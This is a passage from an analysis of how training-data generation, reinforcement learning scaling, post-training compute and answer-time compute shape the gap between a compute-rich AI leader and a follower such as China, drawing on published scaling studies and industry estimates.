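Generating and filtering training data takes compute. A model needs about a third as much compute to generate or process a token as to train on it, so if the model generating the text is the same size as the model being trained, generation adds a third to the compute for one pass of training. If the generating model is ten times larger, the total is more than four times the compute for training alone. If a model filters text by processing ten tokens for every one it keeps, filtering takes over three times as much compute as training a model of the same size on the tokens kept.

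A leader with ten times the compute can generate and filter much more synthetic text than a follower. If it keeps that text private, the two sides will no longer be learning from the same data. But a follower can get some of it indirectly by querying the leader's models, and good synthetic text can be reused. Whether a shortage of text narrows the gap depends mostly on how well compute can replace text, and experiments so far have used models thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

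### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a large stock of text. The model attempts each problem several times, training makes the successful attempts more likely, and the slightly changed model tries again, as in DeepSeek's training of R1.

Even a small run needs many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), models with 12 to 14 billion parameters trained for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of 1.6 million attempts. If every attempt reached the maximum length, they would contain 27 billion tokens, and generating and training on them would take the larger model about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

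Generating attempts is the same kind of work as running a model for customers, so it should suit the many H20 chips China already has. A Chinese developer could generate attempts on those chips and save its better chips for updating the model. This might make the effective compute gap in reinforcement learning smaller than the gap in top-end chips.

The leading companies are putting much more compute into post-training. According to Qian, SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute was about 5 percent in early 2024 and projects that it will reach 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. Pre-training compute could still grow in absolute terms. If the two companies' total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for computing capacity overall, pre-training compute would rise by about 40 percent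 over that period and post-training compute about 150-fold. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to the increase in post-training compute.

### Whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling

The largest public study of how these gains scale is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025). They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its success rate on new problems followed an S-shaped curve:

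R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, Cmid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 hours, predicted the second half well.

On this curve, the effect of a tenfold gap depends on how far training has gone. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, a leader at the midpoint has half the possible gain, and a follower with a tenth of the compute has 1 percent. When the leader reaches ten times the midpoint compute, it has 99 percent of the gain and the follower has half. If both then increase their compute another tenfold, the follower also reaches 99 percent.

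But that ceiling applies to one model, method and set of problems, and developers can raise it. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a change any follower can copy for almost nothing. Longer reasoning also raised it, but slowed early progress. A much larger model had a higher ceiling and beat the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Longer reasoning and larger models both favour developers with more compute.

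In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fit a different curve, in which the error rate falls as a power of compute. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned faster, but the benefit of size levelled off above 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute because it could take more training steps.

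In a third study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They chose chess because they could vary both stages of training with little compute. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same amount to the success rate. Models with a lower pre-training loss ended up performing better, and those pre-trained on more games improved faster. The pattern also appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. A follower that uses less compute for pre-training may therefore also gain less from reinforcement learning.

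The three curves differ less than they seem to, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale. Shen and colleagues say that a ceiling can't be identified reliably until a run gets close to it. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions from early training were more reliable for some subjects and mixtures of training problems than for others. These findings don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is near a ceiling.

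It is also unclear how much compute should go to reinforcement learning. In the chess models, the best share rose from about 20 percent to 28 percent as the compute budget grew. The SemiAnalysis figures imply a far higher share, but they probably include experiments and data generation, and language models have many more skills to learn than chess models.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

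OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Until recently, final training runs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reasoning methods allowed developers to get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, developers could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

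OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, and rivals were pressuring it to release something. Instead, it seems to have scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

This was the cheap early phase of reasoning training that Amodei described when he discussed R1, and it can't have lasted long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would grow to $2 billion in a year. This is why Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that the trend could last little more than another year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

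The episode also shows why comparisons of training FLOP can mislead. A Chinese model that beats GPT-4.5 with a fraction of its compute isn't necessarily more efficient than OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 did the same. Comparing only final runs would also make the compute gap seem to shrink, because OpenAI's flagship run got smaller. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising over the same period, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

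### Buying tasks to practise on

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and many tasks need an environment, a simulated setting where the model can act and a grader can judge the result. A known answer may be enough for a mathematics problem, but a model practising office work might need a simulated computer, realistic files and a program that checks its work. Epoch AI thinks post-training is limited partly by how fast companies can build environments.

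A developer can reuse each training task many times. Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Using every problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition can work better than adding new examples when a model learns from written-out reasoning. A follower can therefore manage with fairly few tasks in each subject.

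A company can't as easily cut the number of subjects it trains a model on. In the same experiments, training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, the model got better at programming but not at everything else. A company that wants its model to do accounting, chip design and legal research probably has to pay for good tasks in all three.

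An environment costs the same to build however many chips its owner has, which is hard on companies with little revenue. Chinese developers can reduce the cost by waiting, and late buyers might pay a tenth of the original price, according to the ChinaTalk essay on drafting. Qian says China's post-training data industry is at a very early stage compared with the American one, despite government encouragement, and that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data. There seem to be no public figures on the number or quality of their environments. A shortage of chips doesn't prevent them from building more, however, and China has plenty of engineers who could do so.

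### Using more compute for each answer

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. Suppose the leader's model solves 50 percent of a set of equally hard tasks on the first try, while the follower's model, with half as many parameters, solves 20 percent. If a program can check the results and the attempts are independent, four attempts raise the follower's success rate to 59 percent.

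In that case, the follower saves compute in training but uses more for every answer. Four attempts by a model half the size take twice as much compute as one attempt by the leader's model. If the follower also has a tenth of the leader's chips for serving customers, it can complete only a twentieth as many tasks.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less useful. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the BoxNet puzzles, and it solved 3.8 percent of them on the first try. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 34 percent, but it would have solved practically all of them if every puzzle had had the same 3.8 percent chance of being solved on each try. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a business plan.

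Reinforcement learning can reduce the gain from repeated attempts. After training on mathematics, the same model solved 9.9 percent of the puzzles on one attempt and 51 percent within 1,024. But on most of the mathematics tests, training raised the success rate for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024. The trained model used an average of 2.7 different approaches per question, down from 3.2. Shen and colleagues similarly found that in chess, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models' success rate over 16 attempts, and more pre-training often helped more. A follower therefore can't simply multiply the gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts.

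Answer-time compute is most useful to a follower that needs only a few very good answers, for example to find a flaw in a particular piece of software. It is much less useful to one with millions of customers. DeepSeek, for example, blamed a shortage of high-end chips for V4-Pro's price. A follower may also need the same chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, in which case serving more customers leaves less compute to train its next model.
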